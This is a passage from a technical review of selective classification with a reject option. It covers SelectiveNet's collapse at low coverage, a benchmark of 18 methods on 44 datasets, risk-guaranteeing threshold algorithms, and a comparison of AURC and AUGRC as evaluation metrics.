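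Other datasets gave different results. On Stanford Cars, the entropy term reduced the full-coverage error from 37.7% to 32.5%, and by the same rough calculation as before, about two thirds of the gain at 80% coverage came from higher accuracy. On Food101 with softmax response, the error at 80% coverage was 6.57% with or without the term. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, using softmax response on CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, the term halved SelectiveNet's error from 2.6% to 1.3% but raised that of self-adaptive training from 2.2% to 2.6%.

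### SelectiveNet's collapse at low coverage

The SelectiveNet networks trained for 20% and 10% coverage on ImageNet100 had errors of about 49% and 99%. Selecting images by softmax response instead hardly lowered these errors, so the selection head wasn't the only problem. With 100 equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label is wrong 99% of the time. The 10% network's error was 99.00% in every run, which suggests that it gave every image the same label and the same selection score, and so rejected none.

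Feng and colleagues suggest that when the target coverage is low, SelectiveNet can give almost no weight to the vast majority of images and incur only a small penalty. A network that accepts nothing incurs a coverage penalty of λc², where c is the target coverage. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's λ of 32, this penalty is 20.5 for a target of 80% but only 0.32 for a target of 10%, much less than the initial cross-entropy of 4.6 for an untrained network. When the selection outputs are near zero, the loss also divides by a coverage near zero, which could make training unstable.

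Unlike the original, the formula printed by Feng and colleagues penalises coverage above the target as well as below it. If they trained with that version, the penalty would have pushed the average selection output down towards 0.1, which may have contributed to the failure.

The auxiliary head didn't prevent the collapse, probably because the prediction head still learns only through the selective loss. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, which don't target a particular coverage, still worked at 10% coverage.

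### Does each coverage need its own network?

SelectiveNet's collapse would matter less if a network trained for high coverage also worked well at low coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who argue for a separate network at each coverage, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks for five coverages and adjusted each network's threshold to reach each of the five in turn. The selective risks, in per cent and averaged over three runs, were as follows.

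| Trained for | Used at 70% | Used at 75% | Used at 80% | Used at 85% | Used at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | **0.32** | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 75% | 0.31 | **0.48** | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | **0.86** | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | **1.43** | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | **2.43** |

Bold figures are for networks used at the coverage they were trained for. If training for a specific coverage helped, each bold figure should be the lowest in its column, but only the one at 75% is. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% did at least as well as the one trained for 80%, making about six fewer errors in 8,000 answers.

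A user could replace all five networks with the one trained for 80% coverage. At each coverage level, its error is at most 0.07 percentage points higher than that of the network trained for that level. At 75% coverage, 0.07 points is about five images.

The network trained for 90% coverage had a noticeably higher error at 70% coverage, though its results there varied a good deal between runs. Its error was also higher than the 0.42% from softmax response on an ordinary network. The network trained for 70% made about 20 more errors at 90% coverage than the one trained for 90%, as one would expect if training for 70% had neglected the harder images. Any such neglect had no visible benefit, since the network did no better at 70% coverage than those trained for 75% and 80%.

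Geifman and El-Yaniv read the table more favourably. They note that every figure in bold is within the noise of the best in its column, while many of the others are not, and conclude that SelectiveNet optimises for its target coverage. The table is consistent with a small effect of that kind when the two coverages are far apart, but it gives little reason to train a new network for every five-point step in coverage.

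### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues tested whether the methods' advantages hold across a much wider range of data. Their benchmark has 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, from fields such as finance and healthcare. Earlier papers on selective classification had used 13 of them. For each dataset, they used the same architecture for every method and ran a separate 20-trial search for good training settings for each loss. The 18 methods include the plain network with softmax response, SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training (each with and without the swap), and ensembles of ten networks.

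A method's relative error is its selective risk divided by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, so that easy and hard datasets count equally. On problems with more than two classes, the ensemble using average softmax response had a relative error of 0.182 at 99% coverage and 0.117 at 70%. The plain network with softmax response came next, with 0.197 and 0.127. These two methods also did best on two-class problems, where their errors were almost equal. Deep Gamblers was one of the two worst methods on two-class problems, with a relative error of 0.564 at 70% coverage, compared with 0.363 for the plain network.

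They then ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. The ensemble came first at every coverage, but each time at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did significantly worse than the leading methods at one coverage or more, while self-adaptive training and the plain network never did. The result shows that the advantage of training to abstain, clear in the original papers, is hard to find across datasets, but it doesn't prove that the leading methods are equal. With so many methods and only a few dozen datasets, average ranks must be several places apart to differ significantly.

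The results on Cats vs. Dogs differ sharply from the overall ranking. These are the selective risks in per cent on its 5,000 test photographs.

| Target coverage | Plain network | Ensemble | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training | SelectiveNet | SelectiveNet with softmax response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
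| 90% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 85% | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Deep Gamblers has the lowest error here, although it is generally weak on two-class problems. Part of its lead over the plain network comes from higher accuracy, as the gap at 99% coverage shows. If accuracy were the only difference, the expected error at 80% coverage would be about 1.0%, but it was 0.4%, so its ranking was also better. The benchmark did not test Deep Gamblers with softmax response, so the better ranking could come from either the abstain output or the class probabilities.

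SelectiveNet's error rises from 2.9% to 8.8% when the target coverage falls from 80% to 75%. This jump is possible only because SelectiveNet uses a separate network for each target. Raising the threshold on a single network never adds wrong answers, so its error can grow only because the same mistakes are spread over fewer answers. At the coverages SelectiveNet actually delivered, 78.8% and 73.6%, that could raise the error to at most 2.9 × 78.8 / 73.6, or 3.1%.

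Selecting with softmax response doesn't fix the network trained for 75% coverage, so the labels the network predicts must be at fault. Even among the photographs it ranked highest, its wrong answers made up 6.8% of the whole test set. To save computation, Pugnana and colleagues searched for SelectiveNet's training settings only at targets of 99%, 85% and 70%, so the 75% network may have done badly because its settings were chosen for another target. SelectiveNet with the entropy term showed a similar problem at a different coverage, with its error rising from 4.7% at 95% coverage to 7.9% at 90%.

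## Fixing the error rate instead of the coverage

A team that must release labels with at most 1% errors doesn't know in advance what coverage will achieve that. It needs Pietraszek's bounded-improvement formulation, in which the user sets a target risk r* and looks for the largest coverage that meets it.

The obvious method is to measure selective risk at every threshold on held-out images and take the lowest threshold that meets the target. Unlike setting a target coverage, this needs true labels. The resulting error rate also tends to exceed the target, because measured risk is only an estimate and the search favours thresholds where that estimate happens to be low. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports that when thresholds were chosen from measured risk alone, the risk exceeded the declared limit in up to 73% of trials.

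### Selection with guaranteed risk

In their 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv gave an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled images, the target r* and an acceptable chance of failure δ. The aim is a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds r* with probability below δ. The algorithm is a binary search:

1. Sort the m images by confidence and try the score of the middle image as the threshold.
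2. Count the images answered, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. From n and k, compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk, allowing a chance of failure of δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

For step 3, suppose the true risk at a threshold is b. The probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers is then

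Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k

The probability of seeing so few errors falls as the error rate b rises, so the upper bound is the value of b at which this probability equals the allowed chance of failure. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It uses the binomial distribution itself rather than the approximation used in Hoeffding's inequality.

Suppose a user wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the error is below 0.5% at one threshold chosen beforehand. If there are no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting 0.995ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6, so the user needs 598 answers, all correct. With five errors, the user needs 2,100 answers, and the measured error rate is then 0.24%. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 60,000 answers even with no errors.

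The search tries several thresholds, and each could pass by luck, so the algorithm divides δ among the steps. With 5,000 images there are 13 steps, and a δ of 5% leaves about 0.38% for each. The table gives the number of answers needed to support a claim that the error is below 0.5%.

| Errors among the answers | One threshold chosen beforehand | 13 steps sharing the 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 598 | 1,110 |
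| 1 | 947 | about 1,540 |
| 5 | 2,100 | about 2,900 |

Dividing δ by 13 less than doubles the number of answers, because that number depends on the logarithm of δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof adds up the chances of failure over the steps as if the thresholds were fixed beforehand, but every threshold after the first depends on the errors counted earlier. The proof still works if the true risk never rises as the threshold rises. In that case, wrongly rejecting a safe threshold sends the search only to higher thresholds, which are also safe, so each step has just one unsafe threshold that could be the first to be wrongly accepted. If the true risk sometimes rises with the threshold, the proof has a gap. Later methods avoid this gap by fixing a list of thresholds before looking at the labels.

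### The published guarantees

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with softmax response and δ = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10 they trained a VGG-16 with a full-coverage error of 6.46%, then used half of the 10,000 test images to set thresholds and the other half to check them. The last column of the table is the upper bound calculated from their published counts with the formula above.

| Target risk | Coverage on the checking half | Error on the checking half | Upper bound from the formula |
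| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 5.8% |

On CIFAR-100, coverage was 21% for a target error of 2% and 60% for a target error of 10%. The best-known result is for top-5 error on ImageNet, where an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable. For a ResNet-50, the paper reports a guaranteed top-5 error of 2% with 99.9% confidence. The network answered 59.35% of the checking images, with an error of 1.89%. A VGG-16 answered 53.5%.

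The published counts don't support a confidence of 99.9%. In the half used to set the threshold, the ResNet-50 answered about 14,850 images and got about 269 wrong. If its true error were 2%, it would do at least this well about 5% of the time, but the algorithm allows only a 0.0067% chance of this at each of its 15 steps. The paper's formula gives a bound of about 2.3%, and it also puts the CIFAR-10 bounds above their targets. The paper reports bounds at or just below the targets, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

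The thresholds kept the error on the checking half below the target in all 38 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the cases within each dataset share the same images, so they are not independent. A threshold that truly met the 2% target with 99.9% confidence would need a measured error of about 1.6%, which would probably reduce the ResNet-50's coverage to around 55%.

An error of 0.5% is much harder to guarantee on CIFAR-10. To get the guarantee with 5,000 labelled images and 70% coverage, a classifier can make at most ten errors in its 3,500 answers, even at 95% confidence and with a single threshold. At the rates measured in 2019, softmax response would make about 15 errors on average and SelectiveNet about 11. Both have a true risk below 0.5%, but SelectiveNet would stay within that limit of ten errors less than half the time and softmax response about one time in eight.

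### Coverage at 2%, 1% and 0.5% error

Most comparisons of methods at a fixed error come with no guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues used the same VGG-16 set-up as in their 2022 fixed-coverage results and reported the coverage, in per cent, at which each method's measured test error was close to a target.

| Dataset | Target error | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training | Checkpoint disagreement |
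| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 85.8 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79.1 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 71.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| SVHN | 2% | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | 1% | 93.5 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 70.0 | 70.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
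| Cats vs. Dogs | 2% | 95.1 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 1% | 86.9 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 0.5% | 68.4 | 70.1 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.7 |

The most striking coverage gap is on SVHN at 0.5% error, where softmax response covers 70.0% of images and checkpoint disagreement covers 88.1%. At 80% coverage, however, their error rates differ by only 0.17 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, their error rates differ by 0.41 points at 80% coverage, but their coverage at 0.5% error differs by less than five points.

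The difference comes from the slope of the risk-coverage curve. Rearranging the earlier formula for the change in risk gives the coverage a classifier must give up to lower its risk from R₁ to R₂:

c₁ − c₂ = c₂(R₁ − R₂) / (M − R₁)

Here M is the marginal error rate. Where the curve is nearly flat, M is barely above R₁, so the formula divides by a very small number. For softmax response on SVHN between 80% and 70% coverage, M is about 0.9%, and lowering the error by 0.05 points requires giving up ten points of coverage. On CIFAR-10 in the same range, M is about 5%, and the same reduction requires giving up about one point.

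On a flat curve, small chance differences in the test set can therefore change the coverage a lot. At 70% coverage on SVHN, 0.05 points is about nine errors, roughly the standard deviation expected from drawing a new test set. A slightly luckier draw could move softmax response's coverage at 0.5% error from 70% to nearly 80%. The published standard deviation of 0.09 points, over five training runs, doesn't include this variation. Checkpoint disagreement does seem better on SVHN, since at 88% coverage it made about 115 errors and softmax response made about 175, but the size of its lead in coverage is uncertain.

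If a method's error curve flattens above the target error rate, no threshold meets the target. In the 2025 CIFAR-10 results, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* also reports, the error of softmax response levelled off above 1%, so a user who needed 1% would have had to reject every image. Checkpoint disagreement met that target at 70% coverage.

A weak baseline can also make a coverage gap look too large. On ImageNet, Rabanser and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 10% top-1 error (counting only the most probable class) at 15.2% coverage with softmax response and at 54.4% coverage with checkpoint disagreement. But Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 ResNet-50 had 9.9% error at 65% coverage with softmax response alone. Rabanser and colleagues' baseline evidently ranked its answers unusually badly, and checkpoint disagreement didn't make up the whole shortfall in coverage.

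### One-sided prediction at low error

Gangrade and colleagues designed one-sided prediction for low target errors. They compared it with three other methods on the less accurate ResNet-32 networks. The last column gives Rabanser and colleagues' results for checkpoint disagreement on the same architecture. All figures are percentage coverages.

| Dataset | Target error | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Checkpoint disagreement |
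| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 74.0 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 74.2 |
| SVHN | 2% | 95.8 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | 1% | 90.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 82.4 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 2% | 90.5 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 90.5 |
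| Cats vs. Dogs | 1% | 85.4 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 0.5% | 78.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 |

At 0.5% error, one-sided prediction covers over four percentage points more than the best of the three older methods on CIFAR-10 and Cats vs. Dogs, but less than one point more on SVHN. Gangrade and colleagues suspect that SVHN is too easy to show a larger gain. On CIFAR-10, one-sided prediction still covers less at this error than the VGG-16 with plain softmax response, which covered 71.2%.

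Rabanser and colleagues report the same figures as Gangrade and colleagues for the four other methods, both here and in their ResNet-32 results at fixed coverage. They seem to have copied the figures, so the last column compares networks that two teams trained separately.

The two teams may also have measured error differently. Gangrade and colleagues' formulation limits wrong answers as a share of all images. If their table reports error the same way, 0.51% error at 64.1% coverage is a selective risk of 0.80%. Rabanser and colleagues judged checkpoint disagreement by selective risk, so it would then have met a stricter standard and still covered more of CIFAR-10.

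### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee such as SGR's limits the average error rate over all the inputs that the classifier would answer, provided they come from the same source as the labelled images. It doesn't limit the chance that an individual answer is wrong. Gogulapati set a threshold for softmax response on CIFAR-10 with a target error rate of 5% at 95% confidence. On the test set, the classifier answered 8,480 images and got 175 wrong, an error rate of 2.1%. But 77 of those errors were among the 480 answers closest to the threshold, where the error rate was 16%, well above the 5% target.

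The limit applies to the long-run error rate, so a particular batch can exceed it. If the true risk is exactly 1%, a batch of 500 answers will contain five errors on average, but eight would not be surprising. A confidence level of 99.9% means that about one set of labelled images in a thousand could lead to a threshold with too high a risk, and the user cannot tell whether this has happened. Someone who tries several targets and keeps the most attractive result must divide δ among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that they did not do this for the six or seven targets they tried on each task.

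Fewer labelled images mean lower guaranteed coverage. Gogulapati's threshold for softmax response covered 84.8% of the test set with 1,000 images, 80.4% with 500 and 70.8% with 250. Gogulapati divided the 5% chance of failure among 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of images, so a 5% error target required at least 171 answers without an error, or 220 with one. A classifier with 71% coverage answers about 177 of 250 images, so it could meet the target only by making no errors. Neither the feature-distance score nor the combined score that included it met the target with 250 images. A few confident errors, which barely affect the curve at high coverage, can therefore prevent any guarantee when labels are scarce.

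### Later risk-control methods

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses a threshold through a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold on a list fixed beforehand, the hypothesis is that the true risk is above the target α. A low enough error count rejects that hypothesis and certifies the threshold. With an exact binomial test, the method makes the same comparison as SGR. It also handles other kinds of error, several limits at once, and risks that rise and fall as the threshold changes.

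The Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the thresholds, is the simplest way to allow for many tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues often found it better to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from the most to the least promising, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole of δ, because the procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test. For selective classification, the order shouldn't start at the very highest threshold, because so few images score above it that even zero errors would be weak evidence of a low error rate. For a target error rate of 0.5% at 95% confidence, the first threshold can pass only if at least 598 labelled images score above it, even if the classifier gets them all right.

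Another way to avoid dividing δ is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled data and test only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes guarantees of both kinds for a system that judges mathematical answers using the proof-checking language Lean. Using separate data leaves fewer labels for the test, and if the chosen threshold narrowly fails, there is no other tested threshold to use instead.

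Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected loss averaged over the possible sets of labelled data as well as over new inputs, so there is no δ. The risk can exceed the target for many of those sets as long as the average does not. The original method also needs a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, but selective risk can increase with the threshold, as in the example of the ten photographs.

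Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extended the method to such cases. For selective classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention. This is Chow's loss with the abstention loss set to the target risk, α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. Raising the threshold can turn a right answer into an abstention, which increases the loss from 0 to α.

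The extended guarantee depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled image is left out. Let K be the largest such move, counted in places in the confidence ranking. With n labelled images, the average loss can exceed α by at most

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

With α = 5%, n = 1,000 and an average K of 5, β is 0.95 percentage points. Angelopoulos gives α + β as the limit on selective risk, but the definition of the loss implies α + β/coverage, which adds 1.2 points to the target at 80% coverage. A good ranking usually keeps K small. But if the curve stays close to α over a long stretch, as the softmax response curve does near 0.5% on SVHN, leaving out one image can move the threshold far, which weakens the guarantee.

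Other recent work changes the guarantee. The second stage of Xu and colleagues' method assigns each accepted input a set of possible labels and keeps these sets as small as it can while limiting the risk. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends guarantees from right-or-wrong answers to continuous losses, such as the squared error of a numerical prediction. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) combines an upper limit on selective risk with lower limits on coverage and on the usefulness of the answers, which rules out a classifier that meets its error target by answering almost nothing.

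The 2017 algorithm is still in use. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses it as a comparison method for labelling datasets automatically. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies it to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, where a chemist can set a tolerable error rate and leave the less certain identifications to an expert. As with CIFAR-10, simple confidence scores that need only one prediction were strong baselines.

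*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies risk control to power grids. A screening model selects single-component failures that seem safe enough to skip a full check, and the method keeps the share of skipped cases that would violate a thermal limit to at most α. If operators audit a fraction f of the skipped cases, the bound for the unaudited cases is α/(1 − f), because all the violations could be among them. With α = 5% and a fifth of the skipped cases audited, the bound is 6.25%.

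## Summarising a whole curve in one number

A user who knows which target matters can compare methods at that target, such as 80% coverage or 1% error. Researchers with no particular use in mind often prefer a single number for the whole curve. The table gives four common measures and their values for the ten photographs at the start.

| Measure | Definition | Ten photographs | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
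| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | selective risk, averaged over all coverages | 0.086 | lower |
| E-AURC (excess AURC) | AURC minus the oracle's AURC | 0.055 | lower |
| AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve) | coverage × selective risk, averaged over all coverages | 0.070 | lower |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one | 0.75 | higher |

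The selective risk is zero when the classifier answers one to five photographs, then 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 2/10 as it answers six to ten. The average of all ten values, the AURC, is 0.086. An oracle would rank both mistakes last, for an AURC of 0.031. The eight right and two wrong labels form 16 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher score in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

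Generalised risk is coverage times selective risk. It equals Chow's error rate, the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed AUGRC as a replacement for AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They trace AURC and E-AURC to a 2018 paper by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv. At any single coverage, selective and generalised risk rank classifiers the same way, because one is a fixed multiple of the other. AURC and AUGRC can disagree only because they average over many coverages.

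### How much a single error adds

Suppose the classifier makes an error at confidence rank k, where rank 1 is the most confident of n inputs. The error has no effect until the classifier answers at least k inputs. When it answers i inputs, the error adds 1/i to the selective risk. Averaged over the n possible coverages, its contribution to AURC is

(1/n) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n) ≈ ln(n/k) / n

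The same error adds 1/n to the generalised risk at each of n − k + 1 coverages, so its contribution to AUGRC is

(n − k + 1) / n² ≈ (1 − k/n) / n

Traub and colleagues print n − k − 1 in the numerator, which makes no practical difference on a large test set. The contributions below are for 10,000 inputs, in units of 1/10,000.

| Confidence rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
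| 1 | 9.79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An error at confidence rank 100 counts 6.6 times as much as one at rank 5,000 in AURC, but only twice as much in AUGRC. The AURC weights average 1, so a random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the error rate at full coverage. Errors among the most confident 37% of inputs have above-average weight in AURC.

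Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network makes 708 errors. Joining its published points with straight lines gives an AURC of roughly 0.010 and an AUGRC of roughly 0.008. One more error, at the tenth most confident prediction, would raise the AURC by about 7% and the AUGRC by about 1%. A single mislabelled test image can therefore noticeably change the AURC.

### Two classifiers in opposite orders

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 photographs and get ten wrong. Classifier A is wrong on its most confident answer and its nine least confident ones. Classifier B's errors are all at ranks 80 to 89, counting from its most confident answer.

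| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | **0.90** | 0.88 |
| AUGRC | **0.0145** | 0.0165 |
| AURC | 0.0565 | **0.0180** |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | **1.1%** | 11.1% |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 1.4% | **0%** |

A scores slightly better than B on AUROC and AUGRC, but B is better by a factor of three on AURC. A's one confident error accounts for 92% of its AURC.

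The two curves cross at 80% coverage, where each classifier has made one error in 80 answers. Someone who can check 10% of the photographs by hand should choose A, and someone who can check 30% should choose B. None of the three areas shows that the better choice depends on how many photographs can be checked.

### The case for AUGRC

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk is the right quantity for a patient who has received an answer, because it covers only predictions the classifier has already accepted. They argue that a general comparison of methods should instead use the risk of an undetected error for any input, assessed before the classifier accepts or rejects it.

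They also require a measure to reflect both accuracy and ranking, and to improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. AUROC fails because it ignores how many errors there are. AURC fails because it can improve when AUROC gets worse at equal accuracy, as it does from A to B. AUGRC passes, because for a classifier with full-coverage accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

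and raising either a or AUROC lowers it. It also has a simple meaning. Draw two inputs at random and use the second one's confidence score as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the classifier answers the first input and gets it wrong. (The description in the paper gives a probability twice as large.)

This argument partly depends on defining good ranking by AUROC. Like AUROC, AURC improves whenever an error swaps places with a less confident correct answer. The two measures differ only when some errors move down the ranking and others move up, and someone then has to decide which moves matter more.

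One way to choose between AURC and AUGRC is to ask which coverages people will use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected selective risk for a user whose target coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. AUGRC is half the expected selective risk when the likelihood of a target is proportional to its coverage, so that 80% is twice as likely as 40%. This weighting seems closer to practice when most users want answers to most of their inputs, but a user who needs only a few very reliable answers has reason to prefer AURC.

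Traub and colleagues found the conflict in real data too. On CIFAR-10, they compared Deep Gamblers, using its abstain output, with Monte Carlo dropout, using entropy. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC. Four confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, caused the first four peaks in the Deep Gamblers curve, up to about 27% coverage. The four images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

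They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, the abstain output of Deep Gamblers rose from eighth place to third. But on the original test images, every dataset had a score that was first or tied for first under both measures.

To check that these changes were not due to chance in the choice of test images, they repeated the rankings on 500 resampled versions of each test set and found that the rankings were stable. But they tested for significance as if the resamples were independent evidence, so even very small differences can come out as significant.

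Researchers still use both measures. Rabanser and Papernot describe AUGRC as a way to reduce the bias towards low coverage, but use E-AURC in their own experiments. They also object to using AUROC alone, because a method can improve its AUROC without improving its accuracy across coverages.

### Estimating the area from a limited test set

In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) asked how well a test set estimates the AURC from unlimited data. They showed that in that limit an error's weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with confidence no higher than the misclassified input's. This is the logarithm derived above, with G in place of 1 − k/n.

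A test set gives only an estimate of G, and errors in that estimate matter most for the most confident inputs, where the weight rises steeply. With 1,000 test inputs, their approximation puts the typical error in the weight at about 0.03 for an input in the middle of the ranking (true weight 0.69) and about 0.7 for an input at the boundary of the most confident 0.1% (true weight 6.9).

The error in the estimated AURC shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), up to a constant, where n is the number of test inputs. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 inputs reduces this bound by a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than the factor of 2 for an ordinary average. Experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Amazon reviews split the test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples, and the estimates approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. Because that value was treated as the true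 AURC, the experiments don't measure how much AURC would change with a new test set.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the SELE score, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek had proposed as an approximation to AURC that is easier to optimise. SELE weights each error in proportion to its position, counted from the least confident input, so it did not converge to AURC. Its formula is identical to that of AUGRC, which was proposed as an improvement on AURC.

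Franc and colleagues also stated that twice the SELE score is never less than AURC. Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample with five inputs, in which the classifier is wrong only on the input it is most confident about. AURC is 0.457, while twice the SELE score is 0.4.

They fine-tuned networks for 30 epochs with each of the two measures as the training loss, using cross-entropy in place of the count of errors. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy training, their estimate of AURC lowered the final AURC by about 5% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 1% to 4% on CIFAR-100. The SELE score gave nearly the same results in most cases.

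### Comparing classifiers of different accuracy

AURC favours accurate classifiers, whatever the quality of their ranking. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) needed to remove this effect in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, a study of differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one training example, usually by adding noise during training, which lowers accuracy. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger privacy.

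Stopping the better network's training early, which researchers often do so that both networks have the same accuracy, doesn't work here because each training step uses up some of the privacy allowance. A network stopped early is more private than intended, so the comparison is no longer between the chosen privacy levels.

Rabanser and colleagues instead measured how far each network's curve was from its own oracle curve, averaged over all coverages. This measure, their accuracy-normalised selective classification score, is the same as E-AURC. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over five runs.

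| Method | CIFAR-10, no privacy | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | SVHN, no privacy | SVHN, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax response | 0.019 | 0.205 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.007 | 0.222 | 0.004 | 0.067 |
| SelectiveNet | 0.015 | 0.173 | 0.004 | 0.096 |
| Checkpoint disagreement | 0.009 | 0.152 | 0.003 | 0.027 |

Checkpoint disagreement did best under strong privacy, probably because it needs only one training run. An ensemble of five models must divide the privacy allowance among them, so each model trains with more noise. SelectiveNet has the same problem because it trains a network for each target coverage.

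Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms selective classification beyond its effect on accuracy. The score can't establish this by itself, because it still depends on accuracy. At full-coverage accuracy a, the oracle's AURC is 1 − a + a ln a and random ranking's is 1 − a, so random ranking's score is the difference, −a ln a. This equals 0.067 at 93% accuracy and 0.347 at 50%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Above about 77% accuracy, random ranking scores less than 0.205. So lower accuracy must account for part of the increase on CIFAR-10, unless the private network's ranking was worse than random.

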